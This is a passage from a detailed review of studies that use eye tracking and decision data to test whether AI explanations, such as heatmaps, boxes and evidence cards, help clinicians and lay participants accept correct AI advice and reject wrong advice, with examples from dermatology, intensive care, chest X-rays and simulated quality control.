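In the same study, 116 clinicians diagnosed moles first on their own, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and its explanation. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages of melanomas and of harmless moles they diagnosed correctly) rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, but this increase could be due to chance. However, the explanation raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%.

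The clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often when they saw explanations (79.5% of cases, up from 77.1%). When the AI was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though this difference could be due to chance. Their trust ratings were almost identical whether the system displayed high or low certainty (6.95 and 6.96). The clinicians' trust was a poor guide to when the AI was reliable, so the researchers turned to eye tracking for a more objective measure.

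### Sixteen moles, seen twice

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, eight of melanomas and eight of harmless moles. In the first round, they saw the AI's diagnosis beside each image. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images and AI diagnoses in the same order, but this time the AI also named a feature and outlined it. The researchers did not tell them the images were the same.

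Most of the dermatologists took part online, where software estimated their gaze from a webcam. Webcam tracking is imprecise and sensitive to lighting, so another 25 dermatologists did the same task on site with a head-worn eye tracker. The webcam group had 51 people according to the results, but 50 according to the methods section.

Chanda and colleagues had also retrained the AI to make it more accurate. The new network has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, and it was trained to diagnose partly on images without feature labels. The diagnosis therefore no longer follows from the named features, and the AI can correctly diagnose a melanoma but name a feature that isn't there. The researchers reduced this risk by showing only the explanation with the highest confidence. The earlier system had shown every feature it detected, including doubtful ones.

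| Balanced accuracy | Diagnosis alone | Diagnosis and explanation | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |
| Webcam group (51) | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| Dedicated-tracker group (25) | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |

The gain of 2.8 percentage points amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well. The tracker group gained almost as much as the webcam group, but it had only 25 people, so a gain of that size could easily be due to chance.

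The dermatologists always saw the explanations in the second round, so practice could have produced some or all of the gain. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors rarely recognise medical images they have seen before, although that research used radiology images. But even if the dermatologists didn't remember the images, by the second round they had more practice with the task and more experience with this AI.

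### Did the explanation help dermatologists catch errors?

Higher accuracy could mean that the dermatologists accepted more of the AI's correct diagnoses, rejected more of its wrong ones, or both. The published figures for the tracker group are enough to work out which. The 25 dermatologists made 400 diagnoses in each round. Without the explanation, they agreed with the AI 342 times, and their balanced accuracy corresponds to 336 correct diagnoses. With the explanation, these figures rose to 355 and 345.

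Suppose that the AI's diagnoses were the same in both rounds, as the methods section implies. Let *R* be the increase in the number of right AI diagnoses that the dermatologists accepted, and *W* the increase in the number of wrong ones. Every extra acceptance adds one to the agreement total. There were only two possible answers, so accepting a right diagnosis adds a correct answer and accepting a wrong one removes a correct answer:

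$$R + W = 13, \qquad R - W = 9$$

This gives *R* = 11 and *W* = 2, meaning that the dermatologists accepted 11 more correct diagnoses and two more wrong ones with the explanation. The AI had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its main test set, from which these images came. If it did equally well on the images in the study, it was wrong in 54 of the 400 cases, and the dermatologists accepted 30 of those errors without the explanation and 32 with it.

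In this group, the explanation seems to have reduced under-reliance without helping anyone catch the AI's mistakes. The numbers are small and practice could also have affected them, but they match the 2024 results, in which agreement rose for both right and wrong diagnoses. They don't support the hope that dermatologists would compare the named feature with the lesion and reject the AI's diagnosis when the two didn't match.

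The AI was less accurate (76.9%) on images from a clinic that had supplied no training data, so accepting its diagnoses more readily would be riskier in a clinic like that.

### What the extra fixations mean

The eye trackers counted how many fixations each dermatologist made on each case. The gaze data cover 753 of the 1,216 cases per round, including all 400 from the tracker group but fewer than half of those from the webcam group.

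| Average fixations per case | Agreed, diagnosis alone | Disagreed, diagnosis alone | Agreed, with explanation | Disagreed, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 14.2 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 22.7 |
| Webcam group | 8.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Dedicated-tracker group | 19.4 | 24.9 | 22.6 | 28.7 |

The dedicated tracker recorded roughly twice as many fixations as the webcams, so the absolute numbers depend heavily on the equipment. But in both groups, the dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, and more with the explanation than without it.

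Chanda and colleagues treat the number of fixations as a sign of cognitive load, or mental effort. They suggest that dermatologists who disagree with the AI are re-examining the lesion for inconsistencies, which would be a form of checking. This is plausible, but difficult lesions probably lead to both more looking and more disagreement, even if the dermatologist ignores the AI. Individual habits could matter too. Less experienced dermatologists made more fixations in general, so if they also disagreed with the AI more often, they would raise the average for disagreements even if nobody looked longer at disputed cases. Comparing each dermatologist's disputed cases with their own undisputed ones would remove this last problem.

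The counts also cover the whole time a case was on the screen. A dermatologist may have looked longer because they already disagreed with the AI, or may have come to disagree because they looked longer and found something.

#### More to look at

The explanation put extra text and an outline on the screen, and people make more fixations when there is more to look at. It added 2.5 fixations per case (18%) when the dermatologist agreed with the AI and 3.1 (16%) when they disagreed. If dermatologists had used the explanation mainly to scrutinise diagnoses they doubted, the percentage increase should have been larger when they disagreed. There is some sign of this in the webcam group (28% when they disagreed compared with 20% when they agreed), but not in the data from the more precise tracker (15% compared with 16%).

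The average fixation lasted 309 milliseconds, so the explanation added less than a second of looking in either case. Reading a phrase such as "thick reticular or branched lines" could take most of that time, so the dermatologists may have inspected the lesion no more closely than before, or less closely. We can't tell from the main results, because they cover fixations on the whole screen and don't separate the explanation from the lesion.

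Chanda and colleagues also compared the two rounds for the cases the AI got wrong, where extra checking would help most, and found no significant difference. But the AI made few errors, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Even separate counts for the lesion and the explanation would need careful interpretation. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured gaze on the image and on the AI's advice separately. They caution that frequent switching between the two can reflect uncertainty or a demanding interface, not only checking the evidence.

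### Experience, difficulty and a claim about fatigue

More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations. The correlation between experience and the average number of fixations was −0.44 with the diagnosis alone and −0.31 with the explanation. The correlation was much stronger in the tracker group (−0.78 and −0.61). The webcam group showed no significant relationship in either round. The paper gives that group's second correlation as +0.37, so either the relationship reversed or a minus sign is missing.

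A low fixation count in an experienced dermatologist probably reflects quick recognition, as in the studies of skilled radiologists who search less of an image. In a beginner, it might mean that they accepted the AI's answer without much inspection. So fixation counts can't serve as a general test of whether a clinician is relying too much on the AI. Experience also didn't predict who benefited from the explanation (a correlation of −0.08).

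To measure how difficult each image was, the researchers calculated how much the dermatologists disagreed about it. They used entropy, which for two possible answers is usually defined as

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the share of dermatologists who diagnosed melanoma. *H* is 0 if they all give the same answer, 0.81 if they split three to one, and 1 if they split evenly. However, the dermatologists had all seen the AI's diagnosis, so a hard lesion would count as easy if everyone followed the AI, even if the AI was wrong.

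When dermatologists saw only the AI's diagnosis, they made slightly more fixations on difficult images (the correlation between difficulty and fixations was 0.14). When they also saw the explanation, the correlation was 0.01. Gesundheitsindustrie BW's press release on the study, *Explainable artificial intelligence increases the accuracy and endurance of dermatologists*, presents this as a drop in effort on challenging cases. In it, senior author Titus Brinker says explainable AI "can help prevent fatigue".

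The data don't support this claim. When dermatologists saw the explanation, a small correlation of 0.13 remained within each group, down from 0.24 in the webcam group but slightly up from 0.11 in the tracker group. It could have disappeared in the combined data because the two trackers recorded such different numbers of fixations. For example, if the tracker group disagreed less about its images, it would have contributed many cases with high fixation counts and low difficulty scores, which would offset the correlation within each group.

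Even a weaker correlation wouldn't show that difficult cases had become less tiring, because it could also result from dermatologists making more fixations on the easy cases. The average number of fixations rose with the explanation whether or not the dermatologist agreed with the AI, so if fixations measure effort, the explanation increased it. The paper is more cautious than the press release. It suggests that explanations did not reduce cognitive load but may have redirected it towards understanding the AI's reasons. To measure fatigue, the researchers would need a much longer session than 16 images.

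### A right verdict with a box in the wrong place

An AI can give the right diagnosis with the wrong explanation, a combination the dermatology study did not test. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld deliberately created it in a simulated chocolate factory for *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023). Participants had up to five seconds to look at a photograph of 81 chocolate bars in a mould and decide whether one was faulty.

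Before each photograph, the participants read a simulated AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay". In one half of the experiment they saw only this verdict, and in the other half a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". Half the participants started with the boxes and half without, which avoids the order problem in the dermatology study.

The verdict and the box were both right in 70% of trials. In another 10%, the verdict of "faulty" was correct, but the box surrounded an intact bar. The AI missed a fault in 10% and falsely reported one in the remaining 10%.

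Müller and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 30 people each time. In the first version some faults, such as air bubbles, were much easier to see than others. The second used only small fractures, the hardest type, on identical bars with even lighting. It gave the clearer results:

| Second experiment, verdict alone → verdict with boxes | Wrong decisions | Trials in which people looked at the fault |
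|---|---|---|
| Fault, with the box on it | 32.7% → 1.9% | 73.5% → 93.9% |
| Fault, with the box elsewhere | 29.3% → 54.1% | 74.9% → 53.6% |
| Fault that the AI missed, so no box | 43.1% → 50.9% | 68.9% → 68.4% |
| No fault, but a false alarm and a box | 9.5% → 6.7% | |
| No fault, and a correct "okay" | 2.8% → 2.2% | |

Correct boxes almost eliminated errors, while misplaced boxes nearly doubled them. Both effects were statistically significant. Both also appeared, more weakly, in the first experiment, where misplaced boxes raised errors from 17.2% to 27.4% and reduced the share of trials in which people looked at the fault from 85.8% to 75.5%. The other changes in the table were not statistically significant.

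When a box was misplaced, participants in the second experiment spent an average of 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when there were no boxes. They took about the same time to decide in both conditions, because they spent some of it looking at the box. Response times alone would therefore not have shown that they were searching less.

When the boxes were misplaced, the share of trials in which people looked at the fault fell by 21 percentage points, and wrong decisions rose by 25. Most of the additional errors were therefore probably search errors, in Kundel and Nodine's terms. But in the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, the changes in gaze looked far too small to explain the cancers that readers missed.

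#### Checking the explanation and rejecting the right answer

The AI had correctly told participants who made these errors that there was a fault, so they would have been right if they had accepted its verdict. They apparently looked at the box, saw an intact bar and concluded that the whole mould was fine. As the substitution account predicts, they checked the AI's evidence instead of doing their own search. The explanation caused under-reliance by leading them to reject good advice.

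The same way of checking worked well for false alarms. Participants found an intact bar in the box, spent less time on the rest of the mould (2.1 seconds instead of 3.9) and were usually right that it contained no fault. Searching less was therefore efficient in one situation and harmful in another, although participants first saw a "faulty" verdict and a box around an intact bar in both. A researcher could not tell from the gaze data alone whether participants had searched enough.

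Without boxes, participants overlooked 43% of faults when the AI's verdict was "okay", compared with about 30% when it was "faulty". When the system could show boxes but showed none, the 43% rose by about eight percentage points, but this increase could be due to chance. People looked at the fault equally often in both conditions. So when an AI misses something, its verdict may cause most of the harm, and the missing explanation may add little.

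Across all trials in the second experiment, the boxes cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5%, because correct boxes were far more common than misplaced ones. Based on the figures in the table, if people behaved the same way, boxes would reduce errors on the faults the AI reported unless more than half of the boxes were misplaced. The harm from misplaced boxes would therefore not show up in overall accuracy.

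#### How far this applies to clinicians

Most of the participants were students with no expertise in the task. Two-thirds of the moulds were faulty, whereas cancer is rare in breast screening. The time limit may also have discouraged a full search. The size of the effects therefore can't be generalized to clinics.

The type of task matters too. On these moulds every irregularity was a fault, so participants only had to find it. A radiologist must also decide whether a shadow is a tumour or a harmless structure, and in the classic lung studies readers had looked at most of the nodules they missed. Müller and colleagues suggest that false alarms did so little harm in their experiment because participants didn't have to make this kind of judgement. They could easily dismiss a box around an intact chocolate bar, whereas a box around an ambiguous shadow could persuade a radiologist that it is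 suspicious.

There is some evidence that misplaced marks have a similar effect in medicine. Müller and colleagues cite a mammography study in which marks on healthy tissue led readers to conclude that women with cancer did not have it. Misplaced boxes also misled one radiologist in Matsumoto and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. The form of the mark could also matter. In an older radiology experiment that they cite, full circles around suspected tumours helped people find those tumours more than broken circles did, but made them worse at finding tumours outside the circles.

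A misplaced explanation probably does more harm when the rest of the image is harder to check. Müller and colleagues give the example of an AI that correctly labels a photograph as a dog but highlights the grass. Anyone can see the dog at a glance, so nobody would conclude that the label is wrong. A magnified image of a mole is closer to the dog photograph, since the dermatologist can see the whole lesion and mainly has to interpret it. A mammogram or a pathology slide is more like the chocolate mould, because the reader may have to search for a long time to discover that the AI was right for a reason it didn't show.

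## Gaze on the advice, the explanation and the original evidence

Chanda and colleagues counted fixations on the whole screen, so they couldn't tell whether the extra ones fell on the mole or on the AI's text. Other researchers put the AI's advice, its explanation and the original evidence in separate places and measure gaze on each. They can then test whether people look at the evidence more when the advice is wrong, and whether looking at it helps them reject the advice.

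*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to act on the difference between right and wrong advice. Looking longer at wrong advice does not meet that definition by itself, so a study needs to record decisions as well as gaze.

### Safe and unsafe drug advice on a simulated ward

An early test of this kind involved drug doses instead of medical images. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while treating six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room contained a mannequin, a monitor showing vital signs, a paper chart and a nurse played by one of the researchers.

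The physicians first assessed the patient and prescribed the next hour's dose of intravenous fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. Then a large screen beside the bed displayed the AI's recommended doses, and the physicians could keep or change their prescriptions. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, without a real AI, and made them safe for four of the patients and dangerously high or low for the other two.

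The screen also showed four explanations at once: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, how that dose would affect the patient's risk of dying soon, which five patient measurements mattered most, and which three past cases had most influenced the AI. None was a heatmap on an image.

The physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe (P = 0.002). Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of the increase to the recommendation itself, and found no sign that the explanations helped the physicians avoid following unsafe advice.

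That conclusion rests on a weak test, because the researchers calculated afterwards that they had too few physicians to detect a difference. Fixations on the explanations rose by 25%, not far below the 37% rise for the whole screen. If 75 and 94 are averages for a single explanation, which is unclear from the paper, the four explanations together gained 76 fixations, about 30% of the screen's total increase.

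The physicians also had little to gain from reading the explanations more closely. Each patient's safe and unsafe recommendations came with the same explanation, so the text contained no new flaw when the dose was wrong. At most, the physicians could have noticed that the reasons didn't fit the dose.

#### Did the physicians recognise the unsafe advice?

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the full experiment. It had 38 physicians, half of whom had usable gaze data. The researchers asked the physicians whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its recommended doses automatically. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

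Most physicians could therefore tell the safe doses from the unsafe ones, but the researchers had made the unsafe doses extreme. The physicians had also just chosen their own doses, so they could spot a problem by comparing two numbers. Far fewer might have noticed a subtler error.

The study design may also have inflated the gaze difference. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind about stopping the AI. If the fixation counts include that conversation, the physicians had more time to look at the screen in unsafe cases, whatever they thought of the advice. Fixations per minute would be easier to interpret.

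The physicians did not look significantly more at the chart or the monitor after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues see this as a lack of outward evidence that the physicians wanted to investigate what was wrong. But the physicians had examined the same patient a few minutes earlier and could have checked the dose against what they remembered. It is much easier to remember that a patient's blood pressure is already high than to remember the exact edge of a shadow on an X-ray, so a radiologist who doesn't look back at the image has probably checked less than a physician who doesn't look back at a chart.

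### How far the advice moved the dose

Because the physicians prescribed both before and after seeing the advice, Nagendran and colleagues could calculate its influence on each dose:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

Suppose a physician first prescribes 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 300, and the physician settles on 150. The influence score is (150 − 100) / (300 − 100) = 0.25, so the physician has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. A score of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

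Unlike a count of agreement, this score reflects only changes made after the advice appeared, but it doesn't measure harm. If the AI had recommended 1,100 ml of fluid instead of 300, a physician with the same influence score of 0.25 would have chosen 350 ml, more than twice as much as after the 300 ml recommendation.

Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in how much safe and unsafe advice influenced physicians, even though the physicians wanted to stop unsafe advice far more often. Physicians changed their noradrenaline dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Some may have refused to let the AI give its dose but still moved their own dose towards it.

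The number of fixations did not correlate with how much the advice influenced the physicians, for either drug and whether the advice was safe or unsafe. With 19 physicians, the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship. Physicians may also have looked at the advice for different reasons. One might stare at a surprising dose because they are considering it, and another because they can't believe it. Only the first would move towards the advice, so the two could cancel out in a combined analysis.

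#### Explanations people looked at and explanations they liked

After the experiment, the physicians rated how useful they found the explanations on a scale from 0 to 4. They rated explanations in general 3.2 on average, but the three past cases only 1.4. The ratings did not correlate with the number of fixations for any of the four types of explanation.

The past cases were the least popular explanation but attracted the most gaze for their size. The physicians looked at these cases 6.1 times as much as they would have if their gaze had fallen at random across their field of view, compared with 3.3 times for the list of important measurements. The past cases probably took longer to read because they were mostly text, while the list was mostly graphical.

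Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports miss key parts of how people use an AI. This is fair, but fixation counts miss key parts too. Physicians may look at an explanation more because it is informative or because it is badly written. They might understand a good chart at a glance and learn nothing from a paragraph that takes ten seconds to read.

People usually blink less when they concentrate. The physicians blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's recommendation and explanations, and 12 times a minute while looking at the chart, monitor and mannequin. By this measure, they concentrated less on the AI, although they fixated on the screen hundreds of times.

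### Does an explanation send people back to the image?

Han and colleagues asked this question about chest X-rays. Their 56 participants were 26 medical students on clinical placements, 18 residents and 12 attending physicians. Each looked at 24 X-rays and decided whether there was fluid around the lung. The AI's answer appeared in a separate part of the screen. The AI was right about 18 of the X-rays and wrong about six, but the participants weren't told how accurate it was.

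Half of the participants could also click a button to open an evidence card, which listed a region to inspect and features to look for there. For example, a participant might have to check whether fluid had blunted the costophrenic angle, the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the chest wall. The card contained no heatmap, confidence score or example image, so participants had to find the feature themselves. It also didn't cover the X-ray, so participants who looked at the X-ray were looking at the anatomy and not at an explanation laid over it.

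| X-rays with wrong advice | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze transitions between advice and X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Gaze transitions per second | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Dwell time on the X-ray | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Wrong advice rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

When the advice was wrong, participants with access to an explanation looked back at the image more often and spent longer on it. These increases in gaze transitions and dwell time were statistically significant, and the guidance account predicts both.

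The evidence that this helped them is much weaker. The percentages correspond to 95 rejections out of 168 with the card available and 86 out of 168 without it, a difference of nine decisions. Han and colleagues treat the difference as descriptive and don't claim that the card improved diagnosis.

Both groups also did little better than if they had guessed between the two possible answers. The wrong advice may have misled them, or the six X-rays may have been very hard. We would need the participants' answers without advice to know which.

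#### How often did participants open the card?

The figures on other actions suggest that most participants left the card closed most of the time. Han and colleagues recorded whether a participant took at least one checking action, which could be zooming in, inspecting part of the X-ray with the interface's tools, or opening the card. When the advice was wrong, the group with the card rejected it in 56.5% of cases. This total is made up of 25.0% in which they first took a checking action and 31.5% in which they took no recorded action. In a further 31.0% of cases, they accepted the wrong advice without any recorded action.

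The last two figures add up to 62.5% of cases with no checking action, so participants opened the card in at most 37.5% of the cases where the advice was wrong. The true figure is probably lower, because by the same calculation the group without the card checked in 28.6% of cases, always by zooming or inspection.

So the card's contents can't have directly caused extra gaze in most cases. The increase might come from the minority of cases in which participants opened the card, or the button may have reminded people that they could check the AI's answer. Developers would want to know which, because a reminder is much easier to build than a good explanation.

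The click and gaze results also conflict on whether participants with the card checked right advice more or less than the other group. The researchers' statistical model implies that they accepted it without a recorded action more often, but the gaze models imply that they looked at the X-ray longer and made more gaze transitions.

#### Did the X-ray get a larger share of the time?

Participants who take longer over a decision usually look longer at everything, so to see whether the card group favoured the X-ray, we can compare the share of time each group spent looking at it. Dividing the number of gaze transitions by the number per second gives an estimated total time of 6.04 / 0.91 = 6.6 seconds without the card and 8.52 / 1.09 = 7.8 seconds with it. Participants looked at the X-ray for 4.26 and 5.12 seconds respectively, about 65% of the estimated time in both groups.

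This estimate divides one average by another, which can give a different result from averaging the individual ratios. For example, someone who makes two gaze transitions in 2 seconds on one X-ray and six in 12 seconds on another has rates of 1 and 0.5 per second, which average 0.75. Dividing the average number of transitions (4) by the average time (7 seconds) gives 0.57. The decision times above are therefore approximate. The conclusion is consistent with the researchers' analysis, which found no significant effect of the card on the share of time spent on the image.

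The participants with the card thus spent about 1.2 seconds longer on each case but divided their time in much the same way as the others. They moved between the advice and the X-ray about 20% more often per second, so the extra transitions weren't just a result of taking longer. All but about 0.3 seconds of the extra time went to the X-ray, and 0.3 seconds is too short to read a card, which is further evidence that the card usually stayed closed.

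An explanation can also reduce the share of gaze on the original evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 16 hospital staff were asked to accept or decline an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. In one condition, each suggestion came with a short written reason, such as reducing overstaffing. With the reasons, the median share of gaze on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. The order of the conditions varied between participants, so practice is unlikely to explain these differences.

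Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by eye, which would be a form of substitution. But staff might also have looked more at the suggestions because there was more text to read. Staff accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions in both conditions. The researchers did not separate good suggestions from bad ones, so we can't tell whether looking less at the plan did any harm.

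The contrast with the X-ray study may be due to how people could use the explanations. They could read and accept a reason such as "reduction of overstaffing" immediately. The evidence card described where to look and what to look for, which gave participants something to do with the image. This is only a hypothesis because the two tasks differ in many other ways, but researchers could test it by giving both kinds of explanation for the same X-rays.

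### The same six X-rays always had wrong advice

Participants in both of Han and colleagues' groups looked back and forth more when the advice was wrong. They may have sensed the errors, but the X-rays themselves could also explain the difference, because every participant received wrong advice on the same six. If those images were blurrier or the signs of fluid were fainter, people would have looked at them longer whatever the AI's advice was.

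Han and colleagues adjusted for a difficulty rating that they gave each X-ray when preparing the experiment, but they acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem. Taib and colleagues' mammography study had less of this problem because its readers saw each case with and without AI. Another solution would be to show each X-ray with right advice to half the participants and with wrong advice to the other half, so that any difference in gaze would come from the advice.

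This problem affects the claim that the card mattered more when the advice was wrong, but not the comparison between people with and without the card, since both groups saw the same advice on the same images. Having the card raised the number of gaze transitions by an estimated 36% with wrong advice and 17% with right advice (strictly, these figures apply to the number plus one). It raised dwell time on the X-ray by an estimated 24% and 13%. Participants with the card may have become suspicious of bad advice, or the card may have made more difference on the six unclear images. For gaze transitions per second, the gap between right and wrong advice could be due to chance.

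The group with the card also had more students (15 of 28, compared with 11 of 28 in the group without it), and the main analysis doesn't adjust for training. Less experienced dermatologists made more fixations in Chanda and colleagues' study. If the same is true of people reading chest X-rays, having more beginners in the card group could explain some of the extra looking.

Some of the advice counted as wrong may have been right. The researchers took the correct answers from the labels in a public collection of X-rays, and they caution that these labels are not independent clinical diagnoses. If a label missed fluid that was present, a participant who looked carefully, saw the fluid and agreed with the AI would have been counted as accepting an error.

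### Does looking at the advice mean relying on it?

Some researchers hope to measure people's reliance on an AI by tracking their gaze on its advice. Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, tested the idea with a puzzle that needed no medical knowledge. Participants saw a structure built from coloured cubes and filled in a grid of 16 squares to show how it would look from above or below. After they had filled in four squares, the AI displayed its answer beside theirs.

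The researchers assigned each participant to one of three AIs. One was always right, one made a small mistake in four of the ten puzzles, and one made large mistakes in all ten. After excluding people with poor recordings, they had data from 35 participants and 347 puzzles.

They measured reliance in three ways. Agreement was the share of the 16 squares on which the participant's final answer matched the AI's. Perceived reliance was the participant's own rating of how much they relied on the AI. The gaze measure was the share of the participant's total time looking at the task that was spent looking at the AI's answer.

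| Correlation with the share of gaze on the AI's answer | View from above (easier) | View from below (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Perceived reliance | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Perceived trust | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The correlation between gaze and agreement was 0.19, which is weak by any usual standard, although Cao and Huang describe this correlation and the one with perceived reliance as strong. Differences in gaze account for less than 4% of the variation in agreement (0.19 squared is 0.036). Cao and Huang also seem to have treated all the puzzles as independent in their test, although each participant solved ten, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The correlations with trust could be due to chance.

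Comparing the three AIs casts more doubt on gaze as a measure of reliance. Average agreement was 98% with the AI that was always right and 55% with the one that made large mistakes, but the share of gaze on the AI's answer did not differ significantly between them. If gaze measured reliance, people should have looked much less at answers from the AI they agreed with less.

Agreement is also a poor measure of reliance here, because a participant who solved a puzzle correctly would match the AI, which was always right, without looking at its answer. The influence formula from the drug study would have been more informative, because the researchers had a partial answer from each participant before the AI's answer appeared.

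The participants' descriptions of their strategies suggest why gaze did not track reliance. Of the 24 who mentioned the AI, 18 said, in effect, that they solved the puzzle first and then compared answers. They looked at the AI's answer to check it or to check their own, but someone copying it square by square could look at it in the same way.

#### The opposite interpretation

Researchers who study automated machinery usually interpret gaze the other way round. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, they generally take more frequent looks at a system as a sign of lower trust. For example, an operator who distrusts a factory process keeps watching it.

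The two interpretations can both be reasonable because people are looking at different things. The operator watches the process itself, where a fault would be visible. The puzzle solver looks at the AI's answer, which may contain an error that can't be seen without further work. In radiology, the X-ray is more like the factory process and the AI's written diagnosis more like the puzzle answer, so gaze on the X-ray is better evidence of checking than gaze on the diagnosis.

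Clinicians who look more at an AI's advice are not always relying on it. The intensive-care physicians looked more at the AI screen when its advice was unsafe, and they usually wanted to stop that advice.

#### Predicting agreement from gaze

Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023) later used the same puzzle data to try to predict reliance before people had finished. In *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, they trained statistical models on gaze and other information from the first part of each puzzle. They report that, from about halfway through, the models could reliably estimate final agreement with the AI and the final share of gaze on its answer.

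This is weaker evidence about gaze than it sounds. To predict agreement, the model also used the puzzle's difficulty and how closely the participant's early answer already matched the AI's. Predicting the final share of gaze from earlier gaze is closer to extrapolation than to detecting reliance. The gaze and other inputs were only weakly related to how much people thought they had relied on the AI.

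Cao and colleagues also found that the AI's accuracy affected how much a person's agreement and perceived reliance varied from puzzle to puzzle, but not how much their gaze varied. They conclude that the three measures differ in fundamental ways. A hospital monitoring its radiologists could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which measure it chose.

### What gaze can and can't establish

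Decisions alone may not reveal whether people properly verified what the AI told them, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RelEYEance*, which presents a gaze-based model of reliance for tasks such as drone monitoring. Judged only on their decisions, a radiologist who accepts correct advice without looking at the image gets the same score as one who inspects it carefully. Eye tracking can distinguish the two because it records where each looked and for how long.

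Eye tracking can't distinguish a radiologist who checks the AI's advice against the image from one who looks at the image assuming the advice is right. Suppose an AI wrongly reports fluid around the left lung, and a card directs the radiologist to the lower left corner. One radiologist reads the advice, examines the corner, sees that it is sharp, and goes back to reject the advice. Another reads the advice, looks at the corner to find what the AI had flagged, assumes that the slight haze there must be fluid, and accepts the advice. The eye tracker might record the same gaze transitions and dwell time for both.

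Gaze data is therefore better for ruling out inspection than for confirming it. A radiologist whose eyes never came near the corner can't have examined it in detail, but one who looked at it for two seconds may have compared it with the AI's description, misunderstood the description or thought about something else.

Even the first of these inferences is difficult in Han and colleagues' study, because they treated the whole X-ray as one area of interest, as Castner and colleagues did in the dental study. Their data therefore don't show whether participants looked at the region named on the card. They also left moves between the card and the X-ray out of their count of transitions, which would be the most direct sign that someone was comparing the explanation with the image. Smaller areas of interest around the features named on the card would give a better idea of what participants were checking.

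*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) offers some support for Han and colleagues' caution that frequent gaze transitions can reflect uncertainty. People chose between pairs of AI-generated pictures, and they switched between the pictures more often when they were less confident in their choice. The rate of switching predicted their confidence with 66% accuracy. The task included no advice, so they can't have been switching to verify it. Participants with the evidence card may have looked back and forth more because the card made them less sure of themselves. That would be useful when the AI was wrong, but it could also lead them to reject correct advice.

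Researchers could test whether participants who look at the evidence are also checking it by asking them to record what they see before they give a diagnosis, for example whether the corner is sharp or blunted. They could then see whether people who looked at the corner described it correctly, and whether they changed their diagnosis to match. If some participants received right advice and others wrong advice about the same image, people who had checked would describe the corner the same way in both groups, while people who had looked only to confirm the advice would tend to describe what the AI had told them to expect.

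Without this kind of evidence, it would be premature to build gaze tracking into the AI itself. Cao and Huang suggest that an AI could monitor a user's eyes and intervene when the user seems to rely on it too much or too little. But a radiologist who glances at a correct diagnosis, sees that it matches their own and moves on would look much like one who accepts it without thinking. Interrupting both would needlessly slow down the first radiologist and teach them to ignore the warning.

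## Reliance experiments with heatmaps but no eye tracking

Many researchers have tested heatmaps by recording only clinicians' decisions. Without gaze data, they can't tell whether anyone inspected the image, but they can measure appropriate reliance directly by comparing how often clinicians follow wrong advice with and without a heatmap. Some of these experiments were much larger than the eye-tracking studies. In one experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice half as often with heatmaps, but in others heatmaps made little or no difference.

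### Mammograms with deliberately altered advice

The most favourable result comes from *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026). Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, three times, at least a month apart. They worked first without AI, then with an AI's recommended category, and finally with the category and a Grad-CAM heatmap laid over the mammogram.

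The categories resembled those of BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. On that scale, 2 means benign, 3 means probably benign, and 4 means suspicious enough for a biopsy. In 30% of cases, the researchers changed the AI's category by one step without telling the radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers wanted the advice to be plausible.

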